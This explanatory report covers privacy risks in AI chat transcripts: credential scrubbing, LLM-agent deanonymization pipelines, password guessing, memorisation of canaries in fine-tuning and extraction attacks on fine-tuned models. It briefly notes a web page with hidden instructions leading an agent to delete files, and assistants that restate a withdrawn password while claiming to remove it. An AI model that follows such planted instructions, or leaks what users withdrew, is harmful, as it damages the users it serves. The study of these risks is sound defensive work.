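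Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI uses a Privacy Filter model for this step. On its page about the model, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and redact too little when context is limited. De Bourcy and colleagues mention that OpenAI has also tuned a version for internal use, so the published recall figures may not apply exactly. They describe the tool as one layer of protection and warn against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity.

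The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. The summary does some of what AOL's user numbers did by connecting one conversation to facts from others. An important difference is that the contractors work for a company that can discipline them and limit what they see, whereas AOL gave its file to everyone.

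Anthropic told Cox that it uses human reviewers too. According to Constantin, Anthropic does this only for users who have turned the setting on, and it removes account identifiers first. Constantin also cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must tell people who will receive their data, even if the recipient can't identify them. A company that removes usernames must therefore still tell users about the reviewers. When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after publication.

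### Revoking keys and keeping them out of chats

The best response to credentials that scrubbing misses is to revoke them, since a leaked credential is dangerous only while it works. The owner of an API key can make every leaked copy useless at once, which AOL and Netflix customers could not do with their released records.

*WildCode Revisited* does not publish the keys it found because some were still in use. This explanation appears in an extended version of a paper presented in November 2025, and the conversations date from May 2024 or earlier, so some keys had kept working for at least 18 months after someone pasted them into a chat. The paper does not give the number of such keys.

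There is similar evidence from public code. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research on GitHub repositories that found many leaked keys stayed valid long after programmers published them. They also cite a count by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, of about 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2024. That figure shows how often programmers publish secrets by mistake, but not how many of the secrets still worked.

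Owners often fail to revoke a key because they don't know it has leaked. AOL said it could not warn the people in its file, but a chat company usually knows which account a conversation came from until it removes the username. It could therefore warn the user whenever its scrubber finds a key. The warning would cover only the credentials the scrubber finds, but people often paste a whole configuration file, and a warning about one key might prompt them to replace the other credentials in it, including a password the scrubber missed.

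Regular expiry protects people who never get a warning. If a firm replaces its keys every 90 days, a key from a year-old transcript no longer works, whether or not a detector found it. Passwords are harder to deal with because people reuse them across accounts and may change them on only one.

Companies can also keep credentials out of the conversation. Kenney and colleagues describe a vault that does this for agents. The user stores a key in the vault along with the address of the service it belongs to, and the agent receives only the name of the connection. When the agent sends a request to that service, separate software adds the key as the request goes out, so the key never appears in the text the model reads or in the conversation logs.

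The researchers tested their company's vault in September 2026 with 16 checks, and it passed all of them. The agent's code logged in to GitHub, but they could not find the key in the files and settings that the code could read. Requests to other websites did not carry the key either. The sample is small, and the company was testing its own product. The researchers also left out some harder cases, such as a service that redirects a request to another address.

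A vault does not stop an agent from misusing a connection it is allowed to use. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page might trick the agent into deleting files without ever learning the key. By Kenney and colleagues' own estimate, on a scale where 25 is the worst, adding the vault cut the risk from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but cut the risk from connections with too much access only from 20 to 15.

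Alias Robotics instead recommends running the model on the user's own computers, so that no outside company receives the prompts. It has a commercial interest in this, since it offers its own cybersecurity models. Running the model locally keeps a firm's credentials inside the firm, but they would still be in its logs, and the firm would have to scrub them before training a model that it shared with anyone else.

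Neither solution helps with transcripts that companies have already collected, and a vault works only if people use it. Kenney and colleagues suggest that chat software should look for credentials as the user types, block them, and offer to store them in the vault. This check would have the same gaps as any other detector, so it would often let through a password like "Biscuit2019". But it runs while the user is still there, so the software can ask the user about ambiguous strings.

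## 2026: what the text around a redaction reveals

Suppose a scrubber finds every copy of every credential in a corpus of chats and replaces each with a numbered placeholder, restarting the numbering in every conversation. A contractor or thief who reads the transcripts might want to know who wrote a chat, which computer system it concerns, or what string a placeholder replaced. Scrubbing credentials does very little to hide the writer, but it hides some credentials completely.

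### A support chat after scrubbing

Here is an invented message to a support assistant. The scrubber has already removed its only credential.

> I'm the only database administrator at a regional water company. Since Tuesday's upgrade the nightly meter import fails on mtr-db02.fennmoor-water.example with "password authentication failed for user meter_import". The password hasn't changed, it's still PASSWORD_1. I'm presenting this migration at a user group in Leeds on the 14th, so I need it fixed.

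The hostname ends in the company's web domain, so a reader knows the employer. The error message has the wording of PostgreSQL, a common database program, and includes the name of the account the import uses. Only one person has the job the writer describes, and the user group's programme would list the speaker's name. Credential detectors aren't designed to flag any of this. Deleting the hostname would help, but a reader could still search for a talk in Leeds about a water company's database.

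Someone planning a break-in would want to know the server, its software, an account name and that the last upgrade went badly. The company can't change these details as easily as a password.

As with the AOL and Netflix data, everything that identifies the writer of the support chat is in the text that the scrubber left alone. AOL removed usernames, but reporters found Thelma Arnold through the searches it kept. A company that scrubs only credentials has not tried to hide the writer, and one that also removes names has done roughly what AOL did. Identifying details may also be more common than credentials, as they were in Alias Robotics' data.

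### Scientists in Anthropic's published interviews

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked people, including 125 scientists, how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the scientists.

The interviewer began by asking each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, so the transcripts contain a lot of technical detail. Li had one model pick out the 24 transcripts that mentioned a published work. Another model, with web search, looked for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each candidate. It gave its highest rating in seven cases. Li then compared the transcripts with the publications, including their methods, timelines and teams, and accepted six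 as matches.

In the seventh case, the scientist had apparently described a paper that was still under review. The search found earlier papers by much the same group, so someone could probably complete the match once the new paper came out. A transcript that nobody can match when it is released may become matchable later.

The six matches are 25% of the transcripts that Li searched but only 5% of the 125 scientists. Finding a paper doesn't always identify the scientist, since a paper with eight authors leaves eight candidates, or 3 bits of uncertainty. Some of the six matches were theses or dissertations, which have one author.

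Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The scientists had said things they might not want colleagues to read. Some doubted their own technical skills, others criticised collaborators, and others described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid.

Li notified Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing more by 8 January 2026.

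Anthropic's reply is reasonable if the participants understood that anyone could read their words. Li doubts that they all did, because the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise not to attribute answers to individuals. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a database has agreed to much less than the interview participants did.

### Matching profiles with language models

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on 33 of the scientists. Their agent gave names for 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names right and two wrong, but they could not fully verify this.

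To measure accuracy, the researchers needed people whose identities they already knew, so they used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It got 226 people right (67%) and 25 wrong, and made no guess for the rest, so 90% of its guesses were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

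A web search depends on a search engine that the researchers can't inspect. They therefore ran a second test with a fixed pool, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The method had four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each person has revealed, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and finds the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
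3. A language model picks the likeliest of the 100 or none of them, and a stronger model checks its choice.
4. The researchers accept the match only if the stronger model's confidence is above a threshold.

The last two steps have the same purpose as the Netflix algorithm's rule of accepting a match only when one candidate clearly leads. For comparison, the researchers adapted that algorithm to 332 facts about people's work and background, such as programming languages, employers and schools. In the table below, recall is the share of people whom a method matched correctly.

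| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix algorithm, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Across all their tests, Lermen and colleagues report up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with almost none for the best method without a language model. In the LinkedIn test, recall was 68.3% when they cut the pool to 1,000 accounts and about 55% with all 89,000. They extrapolate to roughly 45% for a million accounts. The comparison puts the older algorithm at a disadvantage because it worked on tables of ratings. Before language models, though, someone had to turn people's prose into such a table by hand, and the work involved protected most people from being identified.

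In another test based on films, the researchers tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in the site's main film forum to their comments in five smaller ones, using only the films, the apparent ratings and the dates. On average, users had mentioned 2.5 of the same films in both sets of comments. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for users with ten or more. The amount a person has written therefore matters a great deal, and a long session with a coding agent probably gives a reader far more identifying information than an ordinary chat.

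These tests probably overstate the danger to a typical person. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide and may reveal more in posts. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to more careful people. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training. The researchers doubt that this explains the results, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer.

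They calculate that the method would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match in the pool, but their test was too small to support this. For the claim to hold, the method could wrongly match at most about one in a million of the people who have no match, and they tested it on only 5,000 such people. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is in the corpus should expect more false matches than the calculation implies.

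Results on redacted documents are mixed. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Nyffenegger and others in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. Xin and others, whom they also cite, found that commercial tools for removing personal details from medical records and chatbot conversations left enough for an attacker with outside information to infer sensitive facts. Chats are more like the interviews than like court decisions, because nobody edits them for a reader.

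### Why a random key stays hidden

Readers can often work out a masked name, too. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tried to restore masked names, places and dates in Wikipedia biographies, court rulings and artificial clinical notes. Their program searches a collection of background documents for passages relevant to each gap, and a language model then proposes the missing words. It recovered as many as 80% of the masked strings and did better with more background knowledge. At the strongest setting, the collection included the original documents.

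The program depends on finding the masked string in another document. For the court rulings, 64.5% of the masked strings appeared in the top 100 search results from a collection of general material, such as case summaries and invented news articles. When the collection included the original rulings, that rose to 100%. Unlike a city or a judge's name, which appears in many documents, a random API key appears only where somebody has copied it.

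Nor can the surrounding text help someone to guess the key. The argument has four steps:

1. A generator picks the key K evenly from N possible values. For 32 letters and digits, N is 62 to the power 32.
2. The generator does not use the owner's name, employer or conversations. Whatever key it had picked, the user would have written the same chat around it.
3. Let C be everything the attacker knows, including the chat. If no copy of the key remains, C is equally likely under every possible key, so Pr[C = c | K = k] is the same as Pr[C = c].
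4. By Bayes' rule, the two cancel:

$$\Pr[K=k \mid C=c] = \frac{\Pr[C=c \mid K=k]\,\Pr[K=k]}{\Pr[C=c]} = \Pr[K=k] = \frac{1}{N}$$

After reading the whole corpus, the attacker still faces 190 bits of entropy. Making a trillion guesses a second for the age of the universe would give about a 2 in 10^28 chance of success. A better language model would not improve those odds, because the attacker would still lack the necessary information.

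Each film the attacker knows about is in the subscriber's Netflix record, so it supplies some of the 19 bits needed to pick out that subscriber. But facts about a key's owner, such as name, employer and taste in films, supply no bits about a random key, however many the attacker collects. The attacker also has nothing to match these facts against, because the scrubber has deleted the key.

The argument fails if the generator is not really random. If a badly written program derives its keys from the time in seconds, and the chat shows the day the user created the key, only 86,400 candidates remain, or 16.4 bits, however long the key is.

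Redaction also fails if something that depends on the key, such as a copy or a hash, still exists. A copy might be in a leaked configuration file, and a reader can learn from the support chat which company's files to search. A reader can recover the key from a hash only if there are few enough possible values to try, as there were with the taxi numbers.

### Passwords that people choose

People do use their names, birthdays and habits when they make up passwords, so step 2 of the argument is false. Researchers have measured how much this helps an attacker by training programs on leaked passwords and testing them on people whose personal details are also known. *Targeted online password guessing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presents a set of such programs called TarGuess. The security writer Mark Stockley gives its success rates for an attacker who knows details such as a name and birthday,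 and a Lancaster University press release (2016) gives the rate when the attacker also has the person's password from another service.

Newer password-guessing programs use language models or other neural networks. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, by Zou, An and Wang, adapts general language models to the task. *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026) studies attackers who have also seen part of the password.

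| Study | What the attacker knows | Guesses | Users whose password the program guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Personal details | 100 | About 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Personal details | 1,000 | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Personal details | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Personal details and a password from another service | 100 | More than 73% |
| Zou, An and Wang | Personal details | 100 | 12.5% to 31.6% |
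| Zou, Wang and Duan | Personal details, the password's length and one character | 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Zou, Wang and Duan | A password from another service, the length and one character | 10 | 33% to 73% |

The figure for 100 guesses matters most because, as Lancaster University notes, NIST's guidelines at the time set a limit of 100 attempts in 30 days for internet services. An attacker with a few personal details could get into about one account in five without exceeding that limit. The figure for a million guesses applies when the attacker can check guesses without the website, for example because the chat includes a database export containing the password's hash.

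These rates are for ordinary users of websites that had leaks, many of them between about 2011 and 2016. The 73% fell to about a third for users whom Lancaster University calls security-savvy. Guessing from personal details also worked much better on the two Chinese datasets than on the two English ones in the study by Zou, Wang and Duan. Database administrators may choose better passwords than the public, and a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, would stop an attacker who guessed the password.

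A chatbot can't do this without special training. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) gave made-up personal profiles to three small general-purpose models and asked them for likely passwords. The models guessed fewer than 1.5% of the passwords. They were tiny by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the successful programs had all learned from real leaked passwords.

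For passwords, identifying the writer helps an attacker recover the redacted string. Chats seldom include a full name and date of birth, but someone who has identified the writer can look these up. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models could collect details about a person from social media and then guess the passwords such a person would choose. They describe this as a likely use but did not measure how well it works.

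Suppose 1,000 chats each contain a redacted password that somebody made up. If a reader could identify 5% of the writers, about the share of scientists Li matched to a publication, and guess a fifth of their passwords in 100 attempts, the reader would get into about 10 accounts. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people, and the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. For 1,000 random keys, the same calculation gives zero.

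Zou, Wang and Duan cite studies in which 20% to 59% of users reused a password or changed it only slightly. Even after the chat is scrubbed, a reader who identifies the writer can search old leaks for the writer's email address and may find the redacted password there, or a similar one.

### Short codes and partial masks

A short code can be random and still be easy to guess. A random six-digit code has 19.9 bits of entropy, so a thief who gets 100 attempts has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Codes like this protect accounts because they expire within minutes and services limit attempts. A thief who gets 100 attempts at a permanent four-digit code has a one in 100 chance, even if the surrounding text contains no clue.

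Codes that people choose are much easier to guess. Zou, Wang and Duan tested 4-digit PINs from a set of 204,432 that users of an iPhone app had chosen. If the PINs had been random, ten guesses would have succeeded 0.1% of the time. Instead, ten guesses succeeded 14% of the time, and 35% when the attacker knew which digits were in the PIN but not their order.

Some scrubbers and many account pages hide only part of a secret, so that the owner can still recognise it. For a random string, the number of bits left is easy to calculate. A hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, or 4 bits, so 32 of them have 128 bits. If a mask leaves eight characters visible, 24 remain hidden:

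$$(32 - 8) \times \log_2 16 = 96 \text{ bits}$$

At a trillion guesses a second, trying every possibility would take about 2.5 billion years, so the key is still safe. Revealing a fixed opening such as "ghp_" doesn't make the key easier to guess, because it is already public.

Masking protects less when different programs mask different parts of the same credential. If a log shows the first 12 characters of a 32-character hexadecimal key and an error message in the same chat shows the last 12, only eight remain hidden, which leaves 4.3 billion candidates (32 bits). An attacker with a hash to check against could try them all in about six and a half hours at the speed Pandurangan hashed the taxi numbers.

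The characters a redaction leaves visible can also link chats, even when the key itself is safe. Eight random hexadecimal characters have 4.3 billion possible values, so two chats that show the same eight almost certainly contain the same key.

Shorter strings are easier to guess when part of them is visible. A payment card number has 16 digits, and receipts and account pages may show the first six and the last four. The six hidden digits have a million combinations, but the check digit rules out nine in ten of them, which leaves 100,000 candidates, or 16.6 bits.

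Knowing the length of a password that somebody made up makes it easier to guess. In tests by Zou, Wang and Duan, attackers who had personal details and the password's length succeeded within ten guesses 47% to 82% more often than those who had only the personal details. Knowing one character as well generally doubled the success rate compared with knowing neither the length nor the character. A scrubber that replaces "Biscuit2019" with eleven asterisks reveals the length, and one that also keeps the first letter reveals more. A plain label such as PASSWORD_1 hides both.

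### Credentials with a name inside

Some credentials contain information about their owner. A signed token is a login pass that a website writes for a user and signs so that it can later detect any changes. JSON web tokens, the type that Alias Robotics found in the most sessions, consist of two parts of ordinary data in base64, followed by a signature. The data usually include an account number and an expiry time, and often an email address.

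A scrubber that deletes only the signature stops anyone from using the token, but a reader can still decode whose it was. Deleting only the data is also a mistake, because an account number and a time are much easier to guess than a random string, and with some types of signature anyone can check a guess against the signature using the website's public key. The safe choice is to delete all three parts.

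The same problem is easier to see in a database address, or connection string. Removing only the password leaves the account name, the server and the database. In the support chat, the server's hostname alone was enough to find the company.

Each private key has a matching public key that its owner can share freely, so a scrubber that looks for secrets will usually leave the public key in the chat. The public key often ends with a username and a computer name, and GitHub publishes its members' public keys, so a match there can lead to an account. The public key also determines the private key in principle, and the private key stays secret because nobody has a practical way to calculate it. This is a weaker guarantee than the independence argument gives for an API key.

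The table applies these points to common credentials. It assumes that the scrubber has removed every copy in the corpus.

| Credential | What sets its value | What the context gives away | Does deleting it keep the value secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key of 32 random letters and digits | A generator: 190 bits | Perhaps the issuer and the owner, but nothing about the value | Yes, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
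| 16-character password from a password manager | A generator: about 105 bits | Nothing about the value | Yes, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
| Private key | A generator: often 256 bits | A public key may identify the owner | Yes, as long as the mathematics holds |
| Signed token | The website: account details, a time and a signature | Often the account number or email address | Yes, if the whole token goes |
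| Database address | An administrator, who names the server and account and may choose the password | Often the server, the account and the company | Only if the password was random |
| One-time code of six digits | A generator: 19.9 bits | Nothing about the value | It expires before guessing becomes practical |
| Password that a person made up | Memory and habit | Names, dates, pets and old passwords | No |
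| Four-digit PIN that a person chose | Memory and habit | Birth years and anniversaries | No |
| Answer to a security question | A fact about the person's life | Often the answer itself | No |

Someone who has identified the writer doesn't need a guessing program for the last row. A mother's maiden name or a first school is a fact about the account's owner, so they can look it up.

### Secrets that a user asked to withdraw

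People sometimes notice a secret in a draft and ask the assistant to take it out. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, September 2026) found that the assistant often mentions the removal in what it writes next. In one real conversation, a user who was about to send some code to somebody asked the assistant to remove a password from it. The assistant replaced the password with a marker, then repeated the password in a comment explaining the change.

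The researchers searched three public collections of chats and found 26,753 requests to revise an earlier draft. In 2,363 cases (8.8%), the reply mentioned the edit. In WildChat, the rate was 36.8% when users asked to withdraw something and 5.4% when they asked to replace it. Many of these remarks are harmless, such as a note that the assistant removed some attributes from a web page's buttons.

To find out how much such remarks reveal, Zhang and colleagues built 100 writing tasks, including messages, reports and notes on software, and ran them on six models. In the main test, the user asks the model to include an item and then says not to mention it. About half of the finished documents stated that something had been left out. Another model, which saw only the finished document, could name the withdrawn item in about 13% of cases. In a set of 1,239 documents, deleting the sentence about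 the edit reduced the number in which that model could name the item from 303 to 24. Deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length reduced it only to 293.

Credentials leaked less than other items in the test. The reader named 18.7% of the withdrawn personal details but none of the withdrawn credentials, although 53% of the documents about credentials still mentioned a removal. The test included only 72 documents about credentials, covering six different credentials, so it could easily have missed a leak that happens in a few per cent of cases. Such a leak did happen in the real conversation.

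Someone who reads a chat corpus sees the conversation that produced a document as well as the document itself. The password could be in the user's first message, the script and the assistant's comment, and the scrubber has to delete all three copies. Even then, a remark such as "I've taken out the password with your dog's name in it" would remain. That remark would help a lot in guessing a password like the ones in the guessing studies, though not a random key.

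Readers can also tell from a request to withdraw something which details the user considered sensitive. In one test task, the user withdraws a relative's fertility appointment from a schedule meant for a friend, and one model's reply names the appointment while promising to leave it out. A credential scrubber would keep both the user's request and that sentence.

Instructions reduce these remarks but do not stop them. When the researchers told four of the models that the user would forward the entire reply, the share of documents mentioning an edit fell from 59.8% to 36.4%. Telling the models to return only the document, with no notes, reduced it to 27.5%. A filter that deleted sentences about edits worked better. It cut the share of withdrawn items that the reader could name in the chat tasks from 13.7% to 1.3%. But the filter had a list of the withdrawn items and their alternative names,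 which a company cleaning old transcripts would have to work out itself.

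## 2026: what a model fine-tuned on scrubbed chats gives back

Suppose outsiders can use the finished model but never see the company's transcripts. If the scrubber removed every copy of a random key, the model can't reveal it, because the key was never in the training data. The model could still reveal credentials that the detector missed, which by the rough estimates above are in a few dozen to several hundred conversations per million, and possibly more. The chance of that depends on which side of the conversation the missed credential was on, how often it recurred and what else was in the training data.

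### Measuring what a model has memorised

Researchers usually study whether a model gives back secrets by planting canaries, which are fake secrets, in its training data and measuring their exposure. Exposure is highest when the model ranks the true secret first among the possible ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues credit both ideas to *The Secret Sharer*, a 2019 paper by Nicholas Carlini and four others. For a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values, the maximum exposure is 13.29 bits, and an exposure of 4 bits means the true code ranks 625th. Someone trying codes in the model's order would find it on the 625th guess, compared with an average of about 5,000 guesses at random.

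Someone querying the model sees only the text it generates, and the code it ranks as most likely may never appear there. Suppose the model gives the code 2893 a probability of 10%, more than any other single code, but gives all the codes that start with 7 a combined 40% and those that start with 2 only 15%. If the software always picks the most likely next digit, it starts with 7 and never prints 2893. The OpenAI researchers therefore tested separately whether the model printed the code.

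### A code in the message, or only in the reply

Their main text experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, and a standard set of bank customers' questions. The model had to label each question by subject, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 56% to more than 91%. The 10,003 training examples included copies of 64 canaries. Each canary's reply gave the correct label, a made-up customer's name and a four-digit reference code. The customer's message contained the same code in one version and a redaction mark in its place in the other.

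A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to find buttons and input fields in screenshots. Each canary included an instruction to type a code of eight random characters, which was either visible in the screenshot or blacked out. In both experiments, the researchers hid the code when they tested the trained model.

| Model | Where the code was during training | Appearances of each canary | Median exposure, in bits | Highest possible |
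|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Message and reply | 64 | Below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reply only | 16 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Screenshot and reply | 128 | 1.39 | 14.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reply only | 4 | 14.29 | 14.29 |

When the code appeared in both the input and the reply, exposure stayed close to chance, even with each canary appearing 64 times and canaries making up about 41% of the bank examples. A few appearances moved the typical code to the top of the ranking when it was only in the reply. The same pattern held in three other image-reading models and in four Qwen3 text models fine-tuned on a different task.

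The loss helps explain the difference. When the code isn't in the message, the model initially gives each digit a probability of about one in ten, which adds 2.3 to the loss per digit, or 9.2 for all four. It can reduce this only by learning to link the customer's name to those digits. When the code is in the message, copying it brings the loss almost to zero, so training has little left to correct.

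The researchers put a different code in the input to confirm that the models were copying. GPT-OSS-20B then gave the new code every time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91.2% of the time.

Disguised codes gave results in between. In the image experiment with four appearances, moving each character of the visible copy four places along the alphabet or the digits gave a median exposure of 3.05. Also reversing the eight characters raised it to 8.76. Something similar could happen when a user pastes a login in base64 and the assistant replies with the decoded password. But Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a transformation may work much like copying for a model that can already undo it, and many current models can decode short base64 strings.

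### Cleaning only the user's message

These results suggest that a scrubber can make memorisation more likely by cleaning only one side of a conversation. Suppose a user writes, "The login is reports and the password is Biscuit2019. What's the connection string?" The words "password is" help a detector find the password in the user's message. In the reply, the password appears between a colon and an @ sign in a database address, and Privacy Filter can miss secrets embedded in punctuation. If it misses this one, the training example will have PASSWORD_1 in the input and the real password in the target text.

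The canaries that the models memorised most had the same arrangement. The comparison is an inference, because the researchers used made-up codes and did not test scrubbed chats. If it is right, leaving both copies in place would have protected the password better from people querying the model. Scrubbing only one copy also would not stop someone with access to the corpus from reading the password in the reply.

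A real password would probably appear less often than the canaries. Within one conversation, only the first reply that contains it trains the model to recall it, since later replies can copy it from the first. In the WildChat conversations, 34 keys appeared in 84 conversations, or about 2.5 conversations per key. Training on the data several times would multiply the model's exposure to each key.

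When canaries appear only a few times, the results vary widely. GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure was 3.36 bits when all the canaries appeared four times, which would shorten a list of 10,000 PINs to about 970. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 4.11 after one appearance and 9.97 after two. Losing ten bits would destroy a PIN's protection, but a 190-bit API key would still have 180. An attacker can use a memorised API key only if the model reproduces all or nearly all of it.

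The simplest remedy is to drop the whole conversation whenever the detector finds a credential in it. If credentials were as common as among Alias Robotics' users, this would remove less than 0.5% of conversations, or about 1.5% if the detector also flagged 1% of harmless ones, though most of those removed would be about code. The only credentials left would be in conversations where the detector found nothing. Most of these credentials would appear in both the message and the reply, so the model would learn to copy them from the message.

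Dropping conversations would not help with a secret that first appears in the reply. *WildCode Revisited* found 27 conversations with a real secret that apparently had not come from the user. The detector therefore needs to be most cautious on the replies. False alarms also do the most damage there, because the model would learn to print the placeholder.

### Timing and the rest of the data

The number of appearances alone is a poor guide. In another test on the bank data, Schwarzschild and colleagues used canaries that were missing from the message and appeared eight times each. They varied only the timing of these appearances in the training run and whether the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed constant or fell towards zero.

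| Part of training with the eight appearances | Median exposure, constant learning rate | Median exposure, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, later training partly overwrites what the model learned early on, so it remembers the most recent canaries best. With a falling rate, the last examples barely change the weights. The same eight copies of a password could therefore rank at the top or near chance, depending on a learning rate schedule that a company chooses for other reasons.

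How exposed a secret is also depends on the other secrets in the data. The median exposure of canaries that appeared four times rose from 3.36 to the maximum of 13.29 when the training data also contained canaries that appeared a different number of times. In the image experiment, adding canaries that appeared 8 and 16 times raised the exposure of those that appeared once from 4.11 to 6.99. This may be because frequent canaries teach the model to attach a code to a name, which makes the rarer ones easier to learn.

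Real email addresses behave similarly. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted addresses from the energy company Enron's emails into Wikipedia text, each one once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, on different shares of the addresses. They then prompted each model 25,000 times with short snippets of unrelated web text and counted the addresses it produced. The model trained on every address produced 283, while the one trained on half produced only 57. Adding more addresses also made those already in the data up to about 7.5 times easier to extract.

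This favors scrubbing, because removing most of the secrets should make the rest harder to extract. But removing particular secrets can make others easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues removed the addresses that the model had given back, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts, which produced a new set of addresses. The prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, they retrained five models without removing anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models with removals.

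The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses fairly well, so they were probably close to being exposed from the beginning. The experiment differs from chat fine-tuning because the model trained to predict all of the text, including the addresses. Even so, a company that tests its model, deletes the credentials it finds and retrains should run the tests again, because a clean result on the deleted credentials is little evidence about the ones that stayed.

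### Secrets that appear only in users' messages

If the scrubber cleans the replies well but misses a secret in the users' messages, the secret remains only in the input. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this case with personal data in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on three tasks: classifying synthetic financial documents, extracting facts from pathology reports, and writing follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital letters. The documents contained names and other details, but the researchers masked any that would have appeared in the target text. They then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name in a training document and checked whether it completed the name.

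On the financial documents, the share of details the model completed rose from 10.0% before fine-tuning to 11.3% afterwards, so fine-tuning accounted for little of the success. The dataset repeats names like "John Doe", which any model might guess. On the hospital letters, ordinary prompts recovered about one name. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of a name, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to an average of 46 afterwards, but the number of different names did not rise (15 before and 14 after).

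Fine-tuning raised the count in some larger models and lowered it in others. When prompted to recover confidential text, a fine-tuned model produced 46,186 matches with names somewhere in the hospital letters, but the original model, which had never seen the letters, produced 45,637. These matches are therefore mostly guesses at common names, though the researchers conclude from them that their main test underestimates memorisation.

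Szep and colleagues don't specify whether the loss covered the inputs. If it covered only the replies, their small increases are consistent with the canary results. If it covered the inputs too, the model was trained directly on the names, which makes the small increases more reassuring.

*CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) found higher rates with security reports. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on reports about cyberattacks that still contained sensitive details, and calculated the loss only on the replies. In one of their two datasets, the replies were just standard codes for attack techniques, so the sensitive details must have been in the inputs. The attacker had a scrubbed copy of the reports and prompted the model with the text around the redactions.

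| Type of detail | Recovered, first dataset | Recovered, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| Email addresses | 13.6% | 12.9% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 21.9% |
| Port numbers | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Software versions | 19.4% | 20.4% |

A company would face this attack if it trained a model on raw chats and then shared a scrubbed copy with researchers. An attacker could use the scrubbed chats as prompts, and the model might fill in what was removed. A company that plans to share a scrubbed corpus should therefore fine-tune on the same scrubbed version.

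However, the percentages probably overstate memorisation, because they include exact matches the model could have guessed. Port 80, for example, is the usual port for websites, and the model had also trained on a public list of software faults that names many software versions. Batan Arachchige and colleagues suggest that ports and versions leaked more because the same values recur in many reports, and say that removing the repeats would make the data less useful. Removing repeated credentials would reduce usefulness much less, since a chatbot doesn't need to be trained on the same API key twice.

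### Secrets that come back after further training

Companies often train a model again on newer data, and the model may then seem to lose the old data. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker can reverse this loss. They trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text until the models produced fewer correct addresses. The attacker, who had the weights but none of the addresses, fine-tuned the model on 50 of the model's own most confident guesses.

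In GPT-2 Medium, this update raised the number of correct addresses from 42 to 63 out of 100. Across six models the gain was between 6 and 21. A model that had never seen the addresses stayed at 13 out of 100 after the same update, and a model can work out those 13 from the person's name. The extra 21 therefore depended on the earlier training.

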